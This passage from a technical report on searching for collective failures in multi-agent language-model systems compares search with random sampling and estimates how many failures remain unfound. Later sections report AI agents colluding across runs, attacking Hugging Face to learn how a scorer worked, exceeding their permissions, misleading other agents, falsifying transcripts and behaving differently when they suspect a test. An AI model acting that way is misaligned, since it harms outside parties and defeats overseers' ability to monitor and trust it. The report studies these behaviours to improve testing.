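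2. The archive has a row for each scheme and a column for the number of agents that actually retried at once, from 0 to 20. That makes 105 cells. An agent of a type that usually waits may start retrying when it is paid per finished job, so the tester has to measure the column after the run.
3. The score is the share of jobs that nobody finished correctly. It includes correctness because a reward may damage accuracy without mentioning it.
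4. Each new proposal copies a stored one and changes one agent's type or, occasionally, the reward scheme. The tester runs it four times.
5. At the end, the tester reruns every stored mix twenty times under its reward scheme and twenty times with no reward stated. The difference shows what the reward contributed.

If the rewards don't change how agents behave and the random starting mixes fill the first four columns of every row, the search has five copies of the earlier MAP-Elites problem. It gives each copy about a fifth of its proposals, so it needs roughly five times as many as the earlier problem did (own calculations throughout).

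| Stage | Proposals | Runs | Days at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collapse under a particular reward scheme | 4,300 | 17,200 | 12 |
| All 105 cells filled | 38,500 | 154,000 | 107 |
| Final reruns, with and without rewards | None | 4,200 | 3 |

Filling the archive takes less than 1% of the 17.8 million runs needed to try every mix with every scheme four times. If a run lasts 25 rounds, as in the simulated market, and each agent calls its language model once per round, a run needs 500 calls. Finding the first collapse under a particular scheme would then take about 8.6 million calls, and filling the archive would take 77 million. Adding the ten environments as another descriptor would multiply these figures by about ten.

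Writing strategies as programs would greatly reduce the number of model calls a search needs. Willis and colleagues made two calls for each of their 9,216 strategies, about 18,400 in total, and could then run any number of games without calling a model again. A tester could search with such programs and replay only the worst mixes with live language-model agents, as Koren and colleagues searched in a driving simulator that needed little compute before using an accurate one. The tester would still have to use live agents to search for failures that depend on what agents write to one another, such as the majority pressure in Huang and colleagues' discussions.

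## How much more does search find than random testing, and how much is left unfound?

The archive search needs about 154,000 runs to fill its grid, as estimated above. It is worth running only if it finds more failures than the same number of runs chosen without feedback. Most published comparisons come from games, robots and simulated cars. Fair random baselines are rare for teams of language models. FLARE's baselines, for example, could detect only crashes. Search has found up to three times as many failures as random testing on some tasks and fewer on others. The difference also depends on how the random baseline is defined.

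### Two random testers, ten thousand times apart

In the compute example, the obvious random tester fills the twenty places one at a time and gives each agent one of the eight types with equal probability. A group then has 2.5 agents that retry at once on average, and the probability of at least twelve is

Σₖ₌₁₂²⁰ C(20,k) (1/8)ᵏ (7/8)²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 6.9 × 10⁻⁷,

or about 7 in ten million runs. A second tester picks uniformly from the 888,030 mixes, by placing the seven dividers at random among the 27 positions. Of these mixes, 6,435 collapse, so the probability is 6,435 / 888,030 = 0.72%, or one run in 138.

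Both testers could fairly call their method random. The archive search reached its first collapse after about 860 runs, about 1,700 times faster than the first tester and six times slower than the second.

A third tester picks one of the eight types at random, draws its count uniformly from 0 to 20, and fills the remaining places with random agents of the other seven types. The probability of a collapse is 1/8 × 9/21 = 5.4%. The table compares the three testers, and its last column covers a different failure, which needs at least one agent of each of two particular types, like Franco and Gershenson's α₁ and β₁. All the numbers are this report's own calculations.

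| How the tester draws a mix | Chance of a collapse | Average runs to the first collapse | Chance of the two-type failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's type independently | 0.000069% | 1,450,000 | 86% |
| Every mix equally likely | 0.72% | 138 | 54% |
| One type's count evenly from 0 to 20 | 5.4% | 19 | 55% |

Independent draws nearly always produce balanced groups, so they are good at finding failures that need variety but almost useless for finding failures that need many agents of one type. The third tester uses a simple form of *stratified sampling*, which divides the range of a quantity into parts and gives each part its share of tests. A full version would run every count of every type once, which takes 168 runs, nine of which would collapse.

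Stratifying requires guessing which quantities matter, and it works only for quantities that the tester can set directly. But a stratified sample is easy to design, so a search should have to beat one before anyone claims it has an advantage.

### Stratified sampling against fuzzers and a language model

Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of sampling on trained agents in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*. Their tool, AIProbe, uses *Latin hypercube sampling*. To draw b samples, this method divides the range of every parameter into b equal intervals and uses each interval once. AIProbe chooses all its tests in advance, so no result influences a later test.

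A stratified sample of 10,000 tests found more distinct failures in four of five tasks than two adaptive fuzzers, MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, which ran for 12 hours per starting seed and tried many more cases. In one of these four tasks, three agents had to occupy three landmarks without colliding. The sample found 139 distinct failures there, compared with 85 for CureFuzz and 52 for MDPFuzz. The exception was a grid with lava tiles, where CureFuzz found about 214,000 and the sample about 6,800.

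They then described the agent to GPT-4o and asked it to write 10,000 tests of situations where the agent would probably fail. The table counts failures by the standard version of each agent.

| Task | Stratified sample | GPT-4o's tests | Which covered more of the space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 483 | 4,890 | Stratified sample, about 80 times as much |
| Three cooperating agents | 139 | 137 | Equal |
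| Two-legged walker | 7,880 | 8,101 | Stratified sample |
| Flappy Bird | 1,238 | 7,885 | Stratified sample |
| Lava grid | 6,815 | 8,793 | GPT-4o's tests, slightly |

GPT-4o's prior knowledge helped a lot in two tasks, though its tests were usually concentrated in a smaller part of the space. The gap sizes are uncertain, because the paper's comparison with the fuzzers lists 54 failures instead of 483 for the stratified sample in the aircraft task.

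The counts also include tests that no agent could pass. AIProbe checks for these with a separate planner, an outside reference like those used to measure regret. On the lava grid, the planner showed that all 6,815 of the standard agent's failures were on impossible tasks and that the agent had made no mistakes. GPT-4o failed more tests there, but most of those were probably impossible too.

### When search beats plain random testing

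Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) compare quality-diversity search with random testing most directly, in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*. They gave each method 5,000 tests and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. A test was a starting situation for a trained agent, such as the push a spacecraft receives before it tries to land. The archive had 50 × 50 cells, and its descriptors measured the agent's behavior, such as where and how fast the spacecraft first touched the ground. The table gives the number of distinct failing situations each method found, relative to random testing.

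| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Lunar lander | Up to +206% | Up to +152% | No difference |
| Taxi on a grid | Up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing in all three tasks. It was less sensitive than novelty search to the choice of descriptors. On the walker, its lead over random testing fell to as little as 11.5% with other pairs of descriptors, while novelty search ranged from about 20% below random testing to 90% above it.

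Finding more failures did not always mean finding more varied ones. On the lunar lander, MAP-Elites filled 189% more cells with failures than random testing did, but the final states of the failing runs were up to 30% less spread out. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the spacecraft touched down in many different places and then crashed into the same edge of the landscape. The descriptors recorded the landing but not the crash, so one weakness filled many cells. In the other two tasks, the number of cells with failures hardly differed between methods.

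These are small problems, and the experimenters removed all randomness from the simulators, so no score could be due to luck. Lucky scores would be a problem with language-model agents.

### Advantages that disappeared on replication

Problems with MDPFuzz itself partly explain its weak results. The fuzzer keeps a case for further changes if the change lowered the agent's reward or if the run passed through unfamiliar states, and its developers reported that the second rule helped it find more faults. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) reimplemented the fuzzer from its published description and tested it on seven tasks. In most cases, the version without the second rule found more faults. They also found serious errors in the original code. In one task, it stored the final state of each run instead of the starting state, so later tests began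 where earlier runs had ended. AIProbe's lead over MDPFuzz is therefore weaker evidence for stratified sampling than its lead over CureFuzz is.

A second replication concerned simulated driving. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) introduced MORLOT, which learns to control another car, a pedestrian and the weather so that a self-driving program breaks one of six requirements. In the original experiments, it caused significantly more violations than random changes did. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) traced this advantage to a setting in the published code. By default, the code counted a collision in a random test only if the measured distance between two objects reached zero. The simulator's sensors often registered collisions at distances slightly above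 zero, and the code counted these for MORLOT but not for the random tests.

They ran each method 20 times for four hours on each of three routes. The table gives the average number of violations.

| Route | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

When the same judge scored both, search and random testing were statistically indistinguishable. Using different judges had made random testing appear three to five times worse than it was.

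Giamattei and colleagues suspected that MORLOT, which uses reinforcement learning, learned little in four hours because it pursued six goals at once and stored its knowledge in a table of coarse categories. They built a new reinforcement learning tester with a single goal and a neural network, and it significantly outperformed random testing in most of their scenarios. Learning needs enough runs to be worthwhile, so a comparison at one number of runs is weak evidence about how the methods would compare at another.

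### Counting distinct failures

Counting failures rewards a method for reporting the same fault repeatedly, so some studies count kinds of failure. The tool INDAGO trains a small neural network to predict which test environments will make an agent fail, then searches for environments with a high predicted risk. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) extended it to also reward environments that differ from those already chosen. To count distinct failures, they grouped the failing runs by the agent's path, using a standard clustering method, and added a group only if doing so improved the separation between groups by at least 20%.

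Over 50 runs, the new version found a median of 7 distinct failures of a parking agent, compared with 5 for INDAGO. The medians were 5.5 and 3 for a self-driving car, and 1 for both versions for a walking humanoid robot. In the parking task, INDAGO found more failures in total (14.5 against 10), so a simple count would have ranked it higher. The experiment measures what the second goal adds to an existing search and has no random baseline, although an earlier study found that INDAGO beat methods based on random search.

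The number of distinct failures also depends on the grouping rule. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) grouped 961 failures of individual language-model agents by probable cause. Its full method, which checks that the members of a group resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders, produced 505 groups. Without that check, the same failures formed 23 groups, one of which contained 650 failures. A much stricter check produced 665 groups, only 38 of which contained more than one failure. The count of 505 is better supported than 23 because the full method's groups agreed better with a language-model judge on failures held back from the grouping (91.8%, compared with 78.0% without the check). However, a claim that one search found twice as many distinct failures as another means little unless both sets were grouped by the same rule, fixed beforehand.

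### Can a search spend its runs better?

If the gain over random testing is modest, one way to improve the search may be to replace MAP-Elites' uniform random choice of which stored solution to change next. Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *From Admission to Retention*, looked for signs that a stored solution would produce lasting offspring. They used an archive without a grid, which keeps a fixed number of solutions and favours those that are far from any equally good or better one. Solutions with a long line of ancestors were more likely to have offspring that survived for 1,000 generations.

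Acting on such signs did not help. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, they favoured parents with higher scores and measured the result by the *QD-score*, which is the sum of the scores in the archive and so rises with both quality and variety. When the most favoured parent was about seven times as likely to be picked as the least favoured, the QD-score was 4.04 million, against 4.02 million with equal probabilities. When the ratio was about 22,000, the QD-score fell by 44% in an archive of 1,024 solutions and by 64% in one of 4,096, because the search covered much less of the space. Favouring parents with long or short lines of ancestors made no measurable difference.

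These experiments used standard robot benchmarks rather than failure search, and the biases they tested favoured good or long-established solutions. A bias toward rarely reached outcomes, as in pattern space exploration, might still help. By the earlier calculation, it could halve the runs needed in the compute example.

### What a clean result supports

If runs are independent draws from one distribution and each fails with probability p, the chance that all n runs pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n clean runs, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or 0.06% for 5,000 runs. To show with the same confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million runs, the tester needs three million clean runs, or almost six years of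 simulation at one minute per run (own arithmetic).

The limit applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. Ten thousand clean runs with independently drawn agent types would support a limit of 0.03%, which would be correct because the actual rate is far lower. But that limit would not apply to a group that always includes fifteen agents that retry at once. The limit also doubles, to 6/n, if the judge recognises only half of the failures.

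An adaptive search breaks the assumption of independence because each proposal depends on earlier results. In the compute example, an archive search with the wrong descriptor never proposed a mix with more than four agents that retry at once. A million clean runs of that search would seem to put the failure rate below 0.0003%, although 0.72% of all mixes collapse, because the runs are evidence only about the small region where the search was stuck.

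The simplest remedy is to reserve some runs for random testing. A tester with 5,000 runs could use 4,000 for the search and draw the other 1,000 independently from a fixed distribution chosen before seeing any results. If none of those 1,000 runs fails, the limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, regardless of how the search was run.

### Weighting the dangerous tests

Independent sampling is expensive when failures are rare. *Importance sampling* reduces the cost by drawing tests from a more dangerous distribution and correcting for it afterwards. If p(x) is the probability of case x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

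(1/n) Σᵢ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q gives each failure less weight if the test made it more common.

Suppose that the eight types in the compute example really do occur independently and with equal probability. A tester can make each agent the type that retries at once with probability 0.6 instead of 0.125, and divide the remaining 0.4 equally among the other types. About 60% of the test groups then collapse. A collapse with k such agents has the weight

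(0.125/0.6)ᵏ × (0.875/0.4)²⁰⁻ᵏ,

which is 0.0000035 for k = 12. The weighted average comes out at 7 in ten million, as before. A standard error of 10% of that figure takes about 370 runs, while ordinary sampling would need about 145 million (own calculations).

A badly chosen q can hide a failure. For example, a second fault might occur only when no agent retries immediately. Such groups make up 6.9% of all groups under p, but only about one in 90 million under q. The 370 runs would almost certainly miss the fault, and the tester would report a failure rate of 7 in ten million when the true rate is about 7%. Drawing half of the runs from p protects against this, since 185 ordinary runs would include about 13 such groups (own calculations). *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes a related safeguard for self-driving cars, which builds q as a mixture around the most likely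 dangerous scenarios in each separate region. Adaptive stress testing could supply those scenarios.

The best-known application is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a study of self-driving cars. The researchers took a model of ordinary traffic from recorded driving and trained the surrounding vehicles to create dangerous situations more often, while keeping the estimated safety performance unbiased. Training is difficult because most driving is uneventful, so a learner receives very little useful information per step. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility for automated vehicles, "dense" learning drops the long periods when others behave as expected and keeps moments such as a driver running a red light.

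Feng and colleagues reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The speedup is in estimating a failure rate, and it depends on the traffic model being right. It does not mean the method found thousands of times more kinds of failure. They also drove a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to add the other traffic. The following year, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applied dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments.

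For groups of language-model agents, p is unknown, which was also the obstacle to adaptive stress testing. A tester can still assume a p, state it, and store each run with its probability under q. If deployment records later suggest a different p, the tester can recalculate the weights without repeating the runs, provided q gave enough probability to the cases that now matter. MAP-Elites and similar searches don't allow this in their usual form, because the probability of each proposal depends on the whole history of the archive and nobody records it.

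### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

A tester who has found several kinds of failure will want to know how many remain. *STADS* (2018) treats the question as ecologists treat the number of species in a forest. Each run is a captured animal, and each kind of behaviour or failure is a species. The *Good-Turing* estimate of the probability that the next run reveals a new species is

U = f₁ / n,

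where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once in n runs. If 12 types of failure each appeared once in 5,000 runs, U is 12/5,000 = 0.24%, or about one new type in every 417 further runs (own arithmetic).

If the runs are independent, any of them could have come last. Twelve of the 5,000 runs showed a type seen in no other run, and any of these would have been a discovery if it had come last.

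The 0.24% is a probability per run and doesn't directly measure the number of missing types, which could be one fairly common type or hundreds of very rare ones. A second method, *Chao1*, estimates the total number of types by adding f₁² / (2f₂) to the number already found, where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If six types appeared twice, the estimate is 144/12 = 12 missing types (own arithmetic). This estimate tends to be too low when many types are very rare.

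The method can also help when no run has failed. The tester then counts kinds of behaviour, such as the different orders in which agents acted. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the Good-Turing figure is an upper bound on the probability that the next test exposes an error, because a first error would be a new kind of behaviour. With 12 behaviours each seen once in 5,000 clean runs, the bound is again 0.24%, which is looser than the 0.06% from the 3/n rule. It is tighter only when fewer than three behaviours were seen exactly once, and it is an estimate with no stated confidence level.

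Both estimates depend on how the tester defines a type of failure. With the strictest grouping of the *ProbeAgent* failures, 627 of the 665 groups had a single member (own arithmetic), so almost every failure would count as a new type and the estimate would be very high. Sorting the same failures into only 23 broad groups would make the estimate much lower without making the agents any safer.

Adaptive search also biases the estimates, a problem *STADS* examines for fuzzers that use feedback. The estimates assume that the chance of meeting each type stays roughly constant during testing, but an adaptive search deliberately changes it. A search that keeps altering its worst cases meets the same failures again, which turns singletons into repeats and makes the remaining risk look small. In the archive search with the wrong descriptor, no failure appears, so f₁ for failure types and the estimate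 are both zero. A search that rewards novelty may instead collect many singletons that would almost never occur in use. The tester can avoid this bias by calculating f₁ from the reserved independent runs alone, but a reserve of 1,000 runs will usually contain few failures to count.

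## Which collective failures does search systematically miss?

The limits in the previous section apply only to situations that a tester could have sampled. Some failures occur outside those situations, and more runs of the same search will not find them. Each of the five parts of a search can cause a different kind of miss.

| Part of the search | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|
| Search space | Those that need a setting nobody made variable |
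| Judge | Those whose harm the judge does not measure |
| Algorithm | Those that give no sign until every condition is in place |
| Budget | Those that need very many agents or very long runs |
| Simulator | Those that change when agents recognise a test |

Search can miss a sixth kind of failure when the same or similar language models write, take and judge the tests, because they can make the same mistake in all three roles.

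### An unplanned group of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later investigated. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, apparently to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked.

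Most of the trouble came from tasks the agents could not solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the benchmark included 198 tasks no OpenAI model had ever solved. These were 22% of the benchmark (own arithmetic) but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents with impossible tasks had a common interest in deceiving the scorer, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

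The methods in this report assume that the tester decides which agents take part in a run and that other runs don't affect it. OpenAI had chosen one agent per run, but the mix that formed had 1,200 members, and its environment included OpenAI's infrastructure and other companies' services. A search relies on the same assumption when it runs thousands of simulations in parallel and credits each score to one proposal. If agents in different runs can communicate, a proposal's score also depends on whatever else is running at the time, and statistical limits based on independent runs no longer hold.

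A search could have proposed part of this. A tester could have varied four settings: the number of agents running at once, whether they could write to a shared service, the share of impossible tasks and the time limit. With up to five values each, these make at most 625 environments (own arithmetic), which is a small space, and some of them would probably have produced a message board. The attack, however, depended on flaws in real software that nobody had known about, and a simulator built from scratch contains only the flaws its builders put there. Testing with the real software could have exposed the unknown flaws, but it would have needed better containment than OpenAI had.

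Nobody can say whether a tester would have thought of those four settings. One of the three investigators calls the incident "absolutely wild" in the Planned Obsolescence blog post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, but the messaging had precedents. OpenAI dates the first note from one agent to the others to 12 May, and one of its teams noticed messaging and forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack.

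### Notes on a stranger's wiki

The shared service can belong to someone other than the tester. Between 24 May and 2 July 2026, agents in another OpenAI evaluation, which gave them timed research questions, wrote thousands of pages on a public wiki for German-speaking software developers. Lütje (2026) reconstructed the episode in *The Mechanics of a Swarm* from the wiki's archive of 14,591 revisions. The paper's main estimate is that about 876 test runs took part, and other reconstruction methods give 800 to 1,400. The agents settled on common formats for their entries within a day.

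These agents had something to share because some reached the same questions earlier than others. Runs with the same chain of questions started up to 16 hours apart, and their internal clocks ran at different speeds. The first report of an item appeared a median of 3.4 hours before a later group of agents reached the same point. That is an upper limit on the head start, since the later group may not have read the report. A simulator that starts all agents together and advances them at the same pace would remove this advantage, and perhaps the reason to coordinate.

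*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that outcomes in simulated societies often depend on features such as what agents are exposed to, when they act, which institutions constrain them and who has which information. A search over prompts and models holds all of these fixed. It may also produce too little variation in the settings it does change. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) found that language-model agents' responses varied 20 to 300 times less than humans' responses, so a thousand simulated customers may cover far fewer behaviours than a thousand real ones.

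Testers can fill some of these gaps by using real incidents as *seeds*, the starting cases that a search alters. OpenAI has taken the first step by building an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. A search could start from the same case and vary the number of agents or the share of impossible tasks to find out which conditions are necessary for the failure.

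If someone had turned the late May messages into such a test, it might have revealed the danger before July. But a search that modifies past incidents mostly finds similar ones, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may look different.

### When the harm looks like success

A search can also run a failing case and record it as a success. This is likely when its designers assume danger comes from hostile members, because some failures come from agents that help each other.

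In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested pairs of agents with FavorBench. The two agents work in the same code repository, and each owns some of the files. An agent that needs a change to the other's file must ask a reviewer. The agents have separate tasks and no shared reward, and nobody tells them to help each other. After two tasks the reviewer stops responding, but each agent can still edit its own files to make changes the other needs. Choudhury and colleagues call such an unreviewed change a *favour*.

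Across four models, agents did at least one favour in 58.8% of runs, and in 95% of runs on a second benchmark based on real repositories. In some FavorBench tasks, the obvious change breaks a service that belongs to a team outside the run. On these tasks, 43.7% of favours broke the service, although a safe alternative always existed. The rate depended on the model and on the kind of task the agents had seen first. It was at most 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and between 42.5% and 75.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

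Neither agent would have caused this harm alone, since one lacked permission to make the change and the other did not need it. A judge that scored only the two agents would still have approved, because owners passed their own tests about 98% of the time and the agents that asked for changes passed more often when they got them. An adversary trained to lower the pair's reward would therefore learn to avoid such favours. ROTATE, which looks for capable teammates that do badly with the target, would also miss these favours.

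Looking for broken rules is not a reliable alternative. In one variant with a single model, the instructions told agents to send their requests only to the reviewer. Direct requests between agents fell to zero, but favours still occurred in 61% of tasks, down from 86%, because owners read the requests in the shared channel and acted on them. Choudhury and colleagues detected the harm by running hidden tests for the absent team, and counted a favour as harmful only if undoing it made those tests pass again. Other judges could copy this design if the tester knows who might be affected.

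A group can be misled even when every message in the log is true. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a company in which personal agents assign their employees to tasks. One agent learns from private messages that its employee, Alice, refuses to work with a colleague who has harassed her. The agent must keep this secret, but the other agents ask for its reasons. In one experiment, it could accept an unrelated meeting at the time the colleague wanted to start the joint task. In 28 of 70 runs, the agent gave this clash as its reason for refusing the task. The clash was real, so a judge that checked the statement against the calendar would find nothing wrong.

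Control runs revealed the excuse. When Alice had no reason to avoid the colleague, her agent asked to move or declined the other meeting in 58 of 62 runs. A judge needs this kind of comparison when the failure lies in an agent's reasons for acting, because a single log may not contain the evidence. Most runs in the main experiment also ended without a valid assignment of tasks. A tester could easily detect that, but could not infer from it alone that agents had misled one another.

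Slow harms may not appear before a run ends. Suppose a group's activity reduces a shared reserve by 1% per round, and the judge reports a failure when less than half is left. After 24 rounds, the length of the energy experiment, 79% remains, and the judge would not report a failure until round 69 (own arithmetic). A judge that scored the trend, or compared it with a planner's result, would catch the problem much earlier.

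Task scores are also a poor measure of coordination between runs. Lütje found no robust positive association between coordination and progress in the 510 reconstructed groups whose progress left a trace. The traces do not show whether answers were correct, so coordination may still have helped. But a judge that compared only task results might have missed hundreds of agents writing on someone else's website. According to OpenAI, the July attack brought no gain in score either, because most of the agents already had an answer the scorer would have accepted.

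Messages are an incomplete record too. Of the 7,254 names in the wiki's request log, 2,578 (36%, own arithmetic) never saved a page or opened one for editing. A judge that read only what agents wrote would have missed them. Lütje therefore argues that test environments should log what agents read and whether their answers were right. Even a full log needs checking. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the July transcripts.

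### Failures that give no warning

Search can miss a failure that needs several conditions at once, because the score stays at zero until the last one is in place. The archive search described earlier got past this problem because its descriptor counted the agents that mattered. If nobody knows what to count, the search has only the scores, which give it no direction while they remain at zero.

Suppose a failure occurs only when six settings each take one particular value out of ten. A random proposal has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it. Changing one setting at a time does little better when the judge scores only whether the run failed, because five correct settings score the same as none. If the judge instead gave a point for each correct setting, a search that started with all six wrong and kept every improvement would need about 130 runs on average (own calculations).

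A tester can get closer to that second situation by scoring the steps that lead to a failure, as the distance term does in adaptive stress testing. OpenAI found two such steps when it reviewed a training run behind the main model in the July incident. Attempts to probe systems outside the task and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more common during training. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. But it had improved its methods with hindsight from the incident, so the monitoring may give less warning of the next kind of failure.

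Shortening runs can accidentally create a flat region. In one FavorBench experiment, owners did favours in 86% of tasks when they had 15 turns per task, 43% when they had eight, and none when they had four. Four turns were enough to do a favour, because owners told to do favours if possible did them in 87% of tasks. A tester who used four turns to fit in more runs would have wrongly concluded that these agents never bypass the reviewer unprompted.

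Language models could propose descriptors when people run out of ideas. The evidence so far suggests that an automatic descriptor sorts cases by whatever it measures, which may not distinguish failures. AgentBreeder's clusters, for example, separated teams by the text of their code. Testers can at least check whether a proposed descriptor separates known failures from ordinary runs. A stricter trial would test whether a model trained only on data from before May 2026 suggests counting messages between supposedly separate runs, because a newer model may have been trained on reports of the incident.

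*Open-ended search* also lets the search space itself grow, for instance by having a model write new environments as code. It could add a setting that the tester left out, such as a service shared between runs. However, more freedom does not guarantee more variety, as Nova Lite's repetitive scenarios in *Kaleidoscopic Teaming* showed. Open-ended search also cannot add anything the simulator is unable to represent, such as an unknown flaw in a real service, so it helps more with a missing setting than with an inaccurate simulator.

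### Groups too large and runs too long

Each proposal takes more agent-hours to test when groups are large and runs are long. If each of the 1,200 agents on the message board had run for two days, repeating the incident once would take 57,600 agent-hours. A search with 1,000 such runs would take 57.6 million agent-hours, or about 6,600 years for a single agent running continuously (own arithmetic). Testing a smaller group would take fewer agent-hours, but the July agents divided the work among themselves, and nobody knows how few would have been enough to produce the incident.

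Judging adds to the cost. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of model calls to investigate one incident, working from about 1,300 transcripts and the message board. At that price, judging 1,000 runs would cost $400 million (own arithmetic). Detecting a failure without explaining it should cost far less.

### When agents recognise the test

Language models can often distinguish a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions per record, such as whether the interaction served a real need. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random evaluation record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

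The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model tested did best. The Anthropic models, for example, rose from 0.76 to 0.89. These scores measure what models can recognise when asked, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted.

The ratings of real-use records depended on which model had produced the records, and all six models in this comparison rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. An agent may therefore find a simulation more or less believable depending on its partners. If so, a search that changes the agent mix may change behaviour partly by changing how real the run appears, and a tester could mistake this for an effect of the mix itself.

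Other studies count how often models mention a test unprompted. *SayDo* (2026) examined the reasoning of models that controlled simulated robots in hazardous tasks. The models voiced suspicion of an evaluation in 19% of episodes with a single response and in 6% of those where they kept controlling the robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it voiced suspicion and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference and occurred in a fifth of episodes, the measured rate of unsafe action would be 36% instead of 39% (own arithmetic). That bias is small, but it would be much larger if models often noticed the test without mentioning it.

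Models may well recognize a test without saying so. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer compares mentions of testing in evaluations with those in real traffic, notes that silence does not show that a model is unaware. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also warns that rates of voiced awareness may be unreliable, and reviews conflicting evidence on whether awareness matters. In one earlier study, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In another, it had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers.

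Agents that suspect they are being tested do not always behave more safely, either. The July agents knew they were in a benchmark, and their reasoning about the scorer was one of the main reasons they kept going. In another 2026 incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported and Taraz and colleagues describe, agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation while acting on the real internet. An agent that wrongly believes its actions have no consequences can be more dangerous than one that believes a tester is watching.

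The larger a group is, the more likely it is that at least one member suspects a test. If each agent independently suspected a test in 6% of runs, at least one agent in a group of twenty would do so in 71% of runs. At 19% per agent, the figure is 98.5% (own arithmetic). An agent that suspects a test can tell the others, which may change the behaviour of the whole group.

If agents behave better when they suspect a test, a search that rewards failure will favour scenarios they take to be real, which partly corrects for the effect of suspicion. If suspicion makes them careless, the search will favour scenarios that look artificial, and the failures it finds may never occur in deployment. A tester can check which is happening by comparing how often agents mention a test in the failures the search kept and in the runs it rejected.

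Making the simulation more realistic helps up to a point. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents looked after the crew of a simulated habitat. Placeholder names, initial equipment readings of zero and timestamps that counted up from zero led them to infer that it was a simulation. After the experimenters fixed these details, the agents stopped calling it a simulation in their reports. The paper notes that the reports are only one channel, so this does not prove that the agents believed the habitat was real.

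*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) checks its simulated population against six known threats to validity, one of which is that agents know the hypothesis being tested. Automated search is especially exposed to this threat because a scenario written to provoke a particular failure may reveal what the tester is looking for.

Replaying real use is more promising. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measured how often GPT-5.2 reasoned about how a grader would score it. The rate was 0.12% in production traffic and between 0.84% and 76% in groups of traditional evaluations. On this measure and two others, simulated deployments came within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic. This is a second reason to start a search from real cases. However, each change the search makes may leave them less realistic, and few logs of connected agents exist to replay.

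### A searcher with the target's blind spots

A language model that writes the tests or reads the logs may share the target's errors. In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues relied on analysis agents to get through the material. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One summarised a deceptive action without making clear that it was malicious. Another, which reviewed the case, replied that the first may have overstated the concern, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the action. Wijk and colleagues found no specific evidence that either analysis agent had understated the deception on purpose.

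The *Trilemma* experiments suggest a more specific blind spot. In 14 runs, an open-weight agent used the meeting as a fixed excuse. A language model read the agent's reasoning and found that in 13 of these runs, the agent rejected inventing a reason but accepted a true, misleading one as honest. A judge built on the agent's model might well apply the same standard and pass these runs. Choosing the test writer, the target and the judge from different model families reduces this risk but does not remove it, as the energy experiment showed.

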